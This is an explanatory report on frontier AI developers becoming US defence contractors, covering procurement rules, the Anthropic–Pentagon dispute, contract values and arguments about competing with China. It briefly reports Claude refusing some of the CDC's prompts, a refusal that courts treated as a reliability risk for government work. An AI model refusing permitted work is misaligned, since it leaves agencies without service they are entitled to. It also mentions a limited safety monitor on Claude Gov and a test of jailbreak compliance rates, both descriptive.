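# Should frontier AI developers act as national-security contractors, and what does that do to them as commercial companies?

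## What does it mean for an AI developer to be a national-security contractor?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (owned by SpaceX), and all of them offer their models to the public or to businesses. A national-security contractor is a company that supplies goods or services to defence or intelligence agencies under contract, directly or through another supplier. Since 2024, these AI developers have increasingly become national-security contractors too. According to eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications* (2026), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all won contracts in 2025 from the US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025.

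Taken literally, the second description covers a great many firms. Software vendors routinely publish notices like Lexmark's *Government End Users*, which licenses the office-printer maker's software to both civilian and defence agencies on standard commercial terms. By this description, Lexmark is a national-security contractor whenever the army installs its software, though few people would think of it as a defence company. The label is therefore not very informative unless we also know how far a given relationship differs from an ordinary sale.

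### The ordinary sale

US agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), whose Part 12 covers commercial products, roughly those that also sell for purposes not unique to a government. Schwabe's *Part 12* (2025), a law firm's comparison, covers the older text and an overhauled one. Both versions require agencies to buy commercial products when these meet their needs, and to make their main contractors use commercial components as far as practicable. (Agencies adopt the overhauled text through class deviations, which are formal departures from the standing regulation; the Department of Commerce (2025) chose 15 January 2026 as its date.) So an agency that wants a language model has to look first at what is already on the market.

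*12.212 Computer software* (2026) requires agencies to acquire commercial software under "licenses customarily provided to the public", as long as the licence is consistent with federal law and otherwise meets the government's needs. The government gets only the rights specified in the licence, and an agency generally cannot obtain more without the vendor's agreement. The Pentagon's supplement contains nearly the same rule, *227.7202-1 Policy*, and adds a preference for competition and fixed prices. An AI developer's public terms include its usage policy, which restricts what customers may do with its models, so by default the same prohibitions apply to an army office as to a law firm.

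The exception for federal law mostly leads to routine edits. AccessAgility's *Federal Government Compliant Terms and Conditions* lists terms in vendors' standard agreements that conflict with federal law. A common example is an open-ended promise by the agency to cover the vendor's losses, because an agency may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated. Removing that promise does not change the product or its permitted uses.

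The exception for the government's needs is far more flexible, because the rule does not define those needs. An agency can decide that it needs a model without the vendor's restrictions, and that the public licence is therefore inadequate, though the vendor can still refuse to change the terms. This is more or less what happened in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a right to "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and in early 2026 the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. The lawsuits that followed put more detail about Anthropic's arrangements on the public record than is available for OpenAI's or Google's.

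For civilian buyers, the vendor's public terms are still the starting point in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), but in 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) showed that it is willing to write its own. GSA, which runs purchasing contracts that other agencies order from, proposed a new AI clause in March. The draft would have given agencies an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose", whatever the commercial licence said, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). A June redraft pulled back from that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that GSA then issued a version around the start of October without waiting for formal rulemaking. Robles (2026), in *GSA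 memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gave 19 October as the effective date and noted that the text included some changes industry had asked for.

### Five forms of the relationship

The simplest form is an agency using the ordinary commercial product. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, did this with Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. A month later, in a separate case under a different statute, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) counted refusals of government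 tasks among the reasons the Pentagon could lawfully exclude the company. These readings conflict less than they seem to, because a refusal that a public-health office can resolve with a few weeks of correspondence could be a serious failure during a military operation, and a product built for the general public carries that risk.

A developer can also reach agencies through another company. Palantir, an integrator that builds data systems for military and intelligence customers, made Claude available to US agencies from November 2024, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* of March 2026. (Anthropic dates its support for the military to June 2024.) In such arrangements, the agency contracts with the integrator or cloud company, and the developer's terms bind that intermediary. Other defence contractors build Claude into their own products, or use it to make them.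 According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, GSA's March draft called a developer in this position a "Service Provider", meaning an entity that provides, operates or licenses an AI system without being a party to the contract. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with every provision of the clause, even though its only agreement with that supplier was a click-through one it could not negotiate.

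Under a prototype agreement, the developer starts building for the government. Section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, lets designated defence officials run prototype projects "directly relevant to enhancing the mission effectiveness" of the department's personnel, or to improving its equipment. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4022* includes pilots, proofs of concept and agile software development in its plain-language notes on these projects. It also describes "follow-on production", meaning contracts to produce or sustain what a successful prototype demonstrated. Prototype agreements are not procurement contracts and fall outside the FAR, so the commercial-licence default applies only if the parties write it in. A 2017 law, printed with the section by GovInfo, directs the Secretary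 of Defense to prefer these agreements for prototyping where appropriate. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, for up to $200 million over two years, was of this type. The developer's contract now has a military purpose, and its own staff usually work on the project. Several sources told Reuters, whose reporting eWeek relays, that Anthropic's staff would be the ones to modify or fine-tune its models for particular defence uses.

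The fourth form is a model adapted for national-security users and, where needed, for classified networks. Anthropic's version, Claude Gov, reached the Pentagon through partner platforms in March 2025. The findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California show how much had to change around it:

- The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects.
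- The usage policy for these platforms was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and it still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.
- The commercial model has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov a limited monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot affect the model.

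A company that tailors its product for the military is more deeply involved in making it but sees less of how it is used. Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and the court describes the limits on that use as purely contractual.

Adapting a product does not by itself make it military, however. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government, including civilian agencies. A product made only for the military, such as a strike-planning system with no civilian buyer, may fail the FAR's definition of a commercial product. According to Schwabe's text, agencies may still treat purchases for defence against cyber, nuclear or similar attacks as commercial. But if such a contract goes to a single supplier without competition for more than $20 million, the supplier loses its exemption from federal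 cost accounting standards and from the rules on certified cost data. Traditional defence contractors routinely show the buyer what their products cost to produce, which a firm that sells subscriptions does not have to do.

### Commercial identity

Moving along this line affects a company's commercial identity, meaning what it presents itself as to customers, investors, staff and the law, including whom it serves, on what terms and for what purpose. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) describes a "dual identity", part private enterprise and part strategic tool. That description is fair but too loose to test, though six parts of the idea can be checked separately.

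| Part | What to look at | Ordinary vendor | Defence contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | Sales to defence and intelligence agencies, direct and through resellers | Could lose them and carry on | Plans the business around them |
| Contract terms | Whose document governs use | The public licence | Terms written for the agency |
| Product design | Differences from the public model | None that matter | Separate model, safeguards or network |
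| Ownership | Who holds the votes, and whether security rules restrict them | Investors from anywhere | Limits on foreign investors' power |
| Stated purpose | Charter and securities filings | Customers or the public at large | National defence by name |
| Reputation | Surveys, customer losses, resignations | Known for the product | Known for the military work |

A company need not score the same on every row. Anthropic had no customer above 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. US accounting rules treat the whole federal government as one customer, so direct federal sales must have been within that 10%, although the figure leaves out federal use that reaches Anthropic through Palantir or a cloud company. By revenue, Anthropic looks like an ordinary vendor, but its contract terms and product design for the Pentagon look quite different, as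 Claude Gov shows. Its reputation is also tied to the government more closely than its federal sales would suggest. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm among the possible results of official actions and attitudes towards it.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

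That wording mentions no country or army, but it does not obviously rule out military work. The same filing lists national security among the fields of expertise intended for the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that can elect most of Anthropic's board. Under the filing, a company organised by the founders would also receive a special share immediately before the share offering completes. That share would carry 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so outside investors who disliked the defence business, or wanted much more of it, could not force a change with their votes alone.

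### One model, three buyers

A developer could sell the same underlying model to a bank, an army payroll office and a targeting cell, which is the staff section that proposes and ranks targets for a commander.

The bank signs the standard terms, perhaps after negotiating over liability, and accepts the usage policy. Vendors and business customers routinely negotiate limits like these, according to Built In. The bank gets the public model with its safeguards active. If the model contributes to the bank wrongly refusing a loan, the bank answers to the applicant and its regulator, and can raise the fault with the developer.

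The payroll office wants much the same thing, help with questions about allowances and back pay. It probably buys through a reseller, and it needs a cloud service the government has authorised for sensitive data because it handles personal records. The developer doesn't need to change the model. A mistake leaves a soldier underpaid for a month, until the office corrects it.

Payroll work for the Department of War differs from banking work in its contract terms. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. The order, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, covers "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured", which includes payroll.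 A developer that rejects the term over autonomous weapons could therefore lose the payroll work too, even though nobody in the payroll office wants to do anything the usage policy forbids.

Nearly everything is different for the targeting cell. The contract runs through an integrator or a prototype agreement, under a usage policy broad enough for intelligence work. The model runs on a classified network, the developer's staff may have tuned it for the task, and the developer can no longer intervene through its safeguards. If the model reads a stack of reports and proposes a building as a target, and an officer approves the strike, the military is responsible for that decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly in February 2026 that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The developer still has a duty to know whether the model is good enough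 for the job and to say so if it is not. Amodei did this for lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic considered beyond what Claude could reliably do.

The developer has to make that judgement mostly from its own testing, since it cannot watch the cell at work. Much depends on the officer, who might catch the model's errors. The D.C. Circuit describes a deployment without an officer, in which the model identifies a target, determines that the criteria for attack are met and launches the weapon. An error that a person might have caught would then lead directly to a strike, which cannot be corrected the next month as a payroll mistake can.

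## How did AI developers enter defence work, and how much is it worth to them?

Google, OpenAI and Meta had written rules against military uses of their AI, but dropped or loosened them between January 2024 and February 2025. Anthropic began making exceptions to its usage policy for intelligence work in June 2024. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had no well-known pledge against military work when it signed with the Pentagon in July 2025.

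### Project Maven and the reversals

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to speed up the analysis of drone video. Software would pick out vehicles, buildings and people so that analysts did not have to watch every hour of footage. Google supplied some of the machine learning. After several thousand employees signed a letter of protest, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff in June 2018 that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the next year.

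Days later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. But in the same document he wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Leaving Maven cost Google very little. Greene had told employees that the contract was worth $9 million. According to internal emails that The Intercept reported in 2018, it was expected to grow to as much as $250 million a year, but even that would have been about 0.2% of the $111 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, took in during 2017. The project continued without Google, and Palantir now supplies its main software, the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to combine intelligence and pick out targets.

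Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" among its forbidden uses. The company then deleted those words but still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or injure people. It said it wanted the policy to make clear that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By December 2024, OpenAI had agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones. In April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a university audience that OpenAI had a duty to do national-security work, took pride in it and "really" wanted to do it, according to Newsio (2025).

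On 4 November 2024, Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, its family of publicly downloadable models, as an exception to Llama's ban on military use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that wide adoption of American open models would benefit the security and economies of the United States and its allies. Three days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services that would centre on data analysis and decision support, according to R&D World. In an essay quoted by eWeek, Dario Amodei has since set out Anthropic's general position that AI should support national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

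Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but it no longer listed anything it would refuse to build.

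These accounts come from the companies themselves, which are unlikely to say that they simply wanted the business. Some commercial motive still seems likely. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) described most of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests, much of it routine office automation, but said the relationship could become huge if the technology became a basic part of computing. A developer that stayed out in 2024 gave up little income that year but risked missing larger contracts later.

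### The agreements of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed prototype agreements with four AI developers in June and July 2025. Each has a stated value of $200 million and covers both "warfighting" and "enterprise" work (the department's ordinary administration). OpenAI's appeared in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), although all four are usually dated to July. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) added Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC. The last name must refer to xAI, because the office's own announcement, CDAO (2025), lists the four companies as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

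The office wanted agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, and wanted the companies to learn what the military needs. The developers described their awards in similar terms. Anthropic called its award a new chapter in a commitment to national security that had begun with federal deployments more than a year before. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025), Google's vice-president for federal sales, expected the tools to help the department address defence challenges and use agents more widely. xAI spoke of faster government services and unsolved problems in science.

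*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) gave much more detail a year later, drawing on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements included a provision for sharing data in both directions. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

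Goodfriend's description fits the stated purposes of the agreements better than it fits any proven use. A prototype for planning supply routes would also fit the agreements' wording, and redactions hide much of what the engineers built. But Biddle also reports that the prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the 2025 agreements led to more than research.

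### Who supplies the Pentagon now

Claude was available on classified networks through Palantir before its competitors were. They caught up in February 2026, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down. A letter from US senator Elizabeth Warren to Hegseth (2026) cites a 23 February report that xAI had reached a deal for classified systems, and OpenAI's 28 February announcement of its own agreement.

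On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that OpenAI and SpaceX already had tools in use for military scenarios, and that the new agreements extended these to everyday operations.

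The eight companies do different things. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly run the clouds on which other companies' models operate, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips. Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July. A place on the list therefore shows that the Pentagon has cleared the way for a company's products, but gives little indication of how much it buys. The announcement gave no prices, and Warren complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase about lawful use.

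The main channel for unclassified work is GenAI.mil, a chat platform that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). More than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors can use the platform. In its first five months, the War Department counted 1.3 million users, who had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents".

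Those numbers show that many people have tried a chat tool, which isn't the same as a large purchase. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official with access to the platform, who said in September that it offered no way to build agents and no connection to an email inbox. The official pays for Claude privately and reported doing in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. This is one person's experience, and features may differ between users.

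The Pentagon, meanwhile, is phasing out Anthropic's models. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the workflows on classified systems had moved and that he expected to finish that month. All the work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael also told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was a party to the dispute with Anthropic, so this is weak evidence about the models. But the speed of the change suggests that the Pentagon can replace a supplier, even on classified networks where that supplier was first.

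OpenAI, Google and xAI are the frontier developers with current, direct agreements. Meta is not among the eight, although integrators can still build on Llama. The Pentagon intends to keep several suppliers. Michael said relying on one model, whoever made it, had been a mistake because the leading company changes so often. A developer that wins a Pentagon agreement therefore gets at most a share of the work, and that share can shrink whenever a competitor releases something better.

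### Developers outside the United States

France has taken a fairly similar approach. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving the military and several public research bodies access to models from Mistral, a Paris developer. Mistral had already agreed in 2025 to work with Helsing, a European defence company, on AI for military systems. One difference is that the French ministry planned to run Mistral's models itself, on infrastructure under French control. Mistral also releases the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of its models, so customers can run and modify them without the company's continued help.

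Chinese developers' ties to the military are harder to establish, because China publishes far less about its contracts. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Beijing developer, on its trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces with AI. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Later that year Reuters reported that Chinese military procurement notices mentioned DeepSeek's models, and a senior American official told Reuters that the company had willingly supported military and intelligence operations.

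The notices show military interest in DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download those, so they don't show that the company sold anything or even knew of the interest. Meta's Llama models can also be downloaded, and in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early version. Meta said they did not have permission. The official's claim about DeepSeek goes further, but it comes from a rival government that did not publish its evidence.

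### What the agreements are worth

If the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full $200 million evenly over two years, the payments would have been $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.8 billion according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The expected completion date in the original notice was within a year, and on that schedule the share would have been about 0.3%.

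The agreement was a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it, because commercial sales have since grown while the agreement's ceiling has stayed the same. Revenue rose about fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), which cites the company's stock-market filing. The same $25 million would have been more than 4% of revenue in an average quarter in early 2025.

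The other three companies differ enormously in size, so the same ceiling equals a much larger share of revenue for some than for others. Their revenue figures below come from Alphabet's results, OpenAI's finance chief and Bloomberg's reporting on xAI.

| Company | Revenue used for comparison | $25 million a quarter as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | More than $400 billion in 2025 | About 0.02% |
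| Anthropic | $16.8 billion, third quarter of 2026 | About 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Annual rate of about $20 billion, end of 2025 | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic | $0.58 billion, average quarter in early 2025 | About 4% |
| xAI | $107 million, third quarter of 2025 | About 23% |

The full sum would have been a major source of income for xAI before SpaceX took it over in early 2026.

All of these percentages overstate what the companies received under the agreements, because a ceiling is only the most the government can spend under an agreement without raising the limit. The government owes nothing until it obligates money, which means legally committing it to the contractor, and the contractor then records revenue as it does the work. Each of the four notices lists $1,999,998 as the amount obligated at signing, which is 1% of the ceiling and about what Anthropic earned every 16 minutes in the third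 quarter of 2026.

Breaking Defense (2025) had some reason to expect more money to follow, because OpenAI's agreement was scheduled to last one year, while the Pentagon's large technology contracts usually spread their headline sums over several years and sometimes a decade. But federal award data in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* show that by the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The other $198 million apparently depended on decisions the Pentagon had not yet made. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* also shows $2.0 million for Anthropic's agreement, though that record dates from August 2025.

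This gap between the ceiling and the orders is common in defence technology. Palantir won a Maven contract in 2024 worth up to $480 million over five years, but by that October it had received only one order under it, for $70 million (Fortune, 2024). In October 2025, OpenAI signed a much smaller agreement with US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. The one-year agreement was for training on an AI platform and was worth up to $3.5 million. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists the full amount as obligated, which is more than OpenAI's $200 million agreement had brought in committed money by March 2026.

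A company like OpenAI has defence income beyond the two agreements. The classified deals of 2026 have no published price. Developers also earn money when the Pentagon uses their models through someone else's product. In July 2025 the CDAO was already offering generative models through an army workspace, its own data platform and Maven. A payment to Palantir or Amazon for such a service does not appear under the developer's name in the award data.

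Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, gave the best clue to the size of this indirect business in a court filing of March 2026. He projected that "hundreds of millions of dollars" of that year's revenue from Department of Defense work alone might be at risk, as reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That is well above the prototype agreement's maximum of $100 million a year, assuming even payments over two years, so most of it presumably came through partners and contractors.

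Rao's estimate may be too high, because Rao was trying to persuade a court that the government's actions would do serious harm. It was also a projection made before most of the year's sales. Even so, the figure is small compared with the rest of the business. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so $300 million would be about 0.9% of that and $900 million about 2.7%. Rao also warned of "multiple billions" in lost revenue, but that covered the whole business, including customers who might leave because of the government's actions, not just what the Pentagon pays for Claude.

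Palantir depends far more on government work than Anthropic does. Its annual report for 2024 attributes about 55% of its $2.9 billion revenue to government customers, American and foreign. If governments had accounted for the same share of Anthropic's revenue, they would have paid it more than $9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 370 times the $25 million that the Pentagon agreement would have paid that quarter at its ceiling.

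SpaceX, which now owns xAI, falls somewhere between the two. Musk said in June 2025 that SpaceX expected about $15.5 billion in revenue that year, including about $1.1 billion, or 7%, from NASA. The NASA figure excludes military launches and satellites. In April 2025 the Space Force had assigned SpaceX launches expected to be worth $5.9 billion over several years. The armed forces were already an important customer for SpaceX before it owned xAI, and xAI's AI agreement is minor in comparison.

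### What else the work might bring

Direct income from defence work is so small that the business case for it has to depend on future contracts or side benefits. The side benefits that developers and observers usually have in mind are security accreditation, access to officials, influence on policy, and sales to civilian agencies.

Accreditation is the easiest to document. GenAI.mil requires authorisation at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, and the May agreements concern Levels 6 and 7, the classified environments. A developer cannot compete for this work without such approvals, though it can sometimes use a partner's. Approval takes time, and Anthropic's vetting lasted 18 months. Microsoft's cloud service with OpenAI's models had approval at the highest classification level some months before OpenAI's own Pentagon agreement, according to Washington Technology's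 *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

Accreditation gives limited protection to a company that already has it. Anthropic lost its classified business within months, despite its clearance, once competitors could run on the same networks. Banks and hospitals may also trust a supplier more if the military has vetted it, but nobody has produced figures to show this.

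The contracts themselves provide for access to officials. According to a passage of Biddle's article reproduced by the AI Now Institute, the companies were to offer "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", describing the dangers that coming models might pose. The contracts' stated aim is to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". A developer that briefs defence officials on what its next model could do gets an early chance to shape how they think about AI and about its competitors. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the claim behind these exercises dubious. Developers can also get this kind of access without defence contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed in August 2024 to let the government's civilian AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

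Evidence of influence on policy is much harder to find. eWeek reported in January 2026 that Anthropic had invested heavily in courting national-security customers and sought a prominent role in shaping government AI policy. Within two months the government had designated it a supply-chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, which led Anthropic to take them offline. Anthropic had been the first onto the classified networks, but that plainly did not earn it much goodwill. A supplier that accepted the Pentagon's terms might have more influence, so Anthropic's experience does not settle the question. But the public record contains no clear example of a decision that went OpenAI's or xAI's way because of their defence work.

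Civilian sales grew alongside the military agreements. xAI announced its Pentagon award together with its addition to GSA's purchasing schedule, which made its products available to every federal agency, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic made a government-wide deal with GSA a month after its Pentagon award, for $1 according to GSA (2025). OpenAI offered agencies ChatGPT for the same price that August, and Google and xAI soon charged even less. These deals brought in users but almost no money, so their value depends on whether agencies later pay full price.

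Military work may not have caused the civilian government sales. OpenAI presented its Pentagon agreement as part of a wider government programme that already included nuclear-weapons laboratories and a pilot in Pennsylvania, where state employees reported saving about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. That pilot began in January 2024, well before OpenAI had its own Pentagon agreement. Agencies already had a reason to buy a popular chatbot that could help with paperwork. The evidence is clearer that a dispute with the Pentagon can hurt civilian sales. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in February 2026, President Trump told civilian agencies to stop using Claude as well.

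## Why do developers present their work as competition with China, and what does it cost them?

Developers often defend their military work by arguing that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI. They rarely point to the income, which has been small. Anthropic has made the argument about China at the greatest length, in Dario Amodei's essays and a policy paper. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI share some of its worries but favor different policies, especially on chip exports.

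### From powerful AI to armed democracies

The argument begins with a prediction that AI will soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagined a government with 100 million such geniuses, which could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He wrote that a nation three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

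Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes what an authoritarian government might do with that advantage. Such governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limits how far they can go, and AI could remove that limit. The paper cites facial recognition and biometric data collection in Xinjiang, where China has heavily policed its Uyghur minority. It also reports that the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

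Anthropic concludes that democracies should lead in AI, ideally by 12 to 24 months in 2028. One reason is that the leading countries would shape the rules for AI. The other is that if Chinese and American developers are nearly level, safety may suffer, because each has a reason to release models before testing them properly and governments may hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models.

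Anthropic wants to secure this lead mainly by restricting China's access to chips. It says Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too little computing power. One analysis in the paper estimates that China's Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), who speaks for Anthropic on national security, told the US Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

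Democracies would also arm themselves with AI. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* called this an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies uses AI to gain military superiority and offers to share AI's benefits with countries that join. His June 2026 essay adds that the coalition should jointly produce AI-powered drones, cyber defences and classified computing capacity. Some of this work has apparently begun. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, "presumably against China and Iran".

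In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei named the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest worry, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse AI. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarises the essay as a call to outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

Competition with China is a weaker argument for selling to the Pentagon than for restricting chip exports. Export controls would slow Chinese laboratories just as much if Anthropic had no defence customers. Defence work helps only if the American military would otherwise have worse AI. That was plausible in 2024, when Anthropic's was the only frontier model available on classified networks. It is less plausible now, because the Pentagon has several suppliers and has replaced one of them within months.

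### Different companies, different remedies

OpenAI puts more weight on spreading American AI abroad. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed a commercial strategy for exporting "democratic AI" while keeping China out. It also asked the government to protect developers' ability to train on copyrighted material, arguing that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not. At the time, authors and publishers were suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted material for training.

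Two months later, the company launched OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments build data centres and adopt its products. The first project was in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, so "democratic" seems to describe where the technology comes from more than who buys it. Amodei's coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries once they met its standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression. Sam Altman told reporters in August 2025 that he was worried about China but doubted that export controls on chips would work, because China could build its own factories or find other workarounds.

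In its submission, also from March 2025, Google supported the security aims of export controls but objected that the Biden administration's January rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies, which include Google. Google had already argued, when it dropped its weapons pledge, that democracies should lead in AI, but it has not campaigned for tighter chip controls the way Anthropic has.

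Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Anthropic about access to models. In a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that closing American models would not keep them from China and would only disadvantage the United States and its allies. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, he told investors that the world would settle on an open standard and that it should be American. Meta was giving away its Llama models, so his argument also supported the company's own strategy. Meta also had little reason to seek a wider break with China, since advertisers there brought it about $18 billion in 2024.

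xAI has published much less on the subject. Elon Musk predicted in January 2026 that on current trends China would have far more AI computing power than the rest of the world, because it was adding electricity so quickly. That is a reason to build power stations and data centres, which Musk's companies do. Tesla, which he also runs, makes many of its cars in Shanghai.

Each company's remedy is thus fairly close to its business. That is a good reason to assess the remedies separately from the premise, though it doesn't show that anyone is insincere. The same premise can support opposite policies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the danger of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation.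 Amodei cites the same danger alongside a proposal for mandatory testing of frontier models.

### What Anthropic gives up, and what it gains

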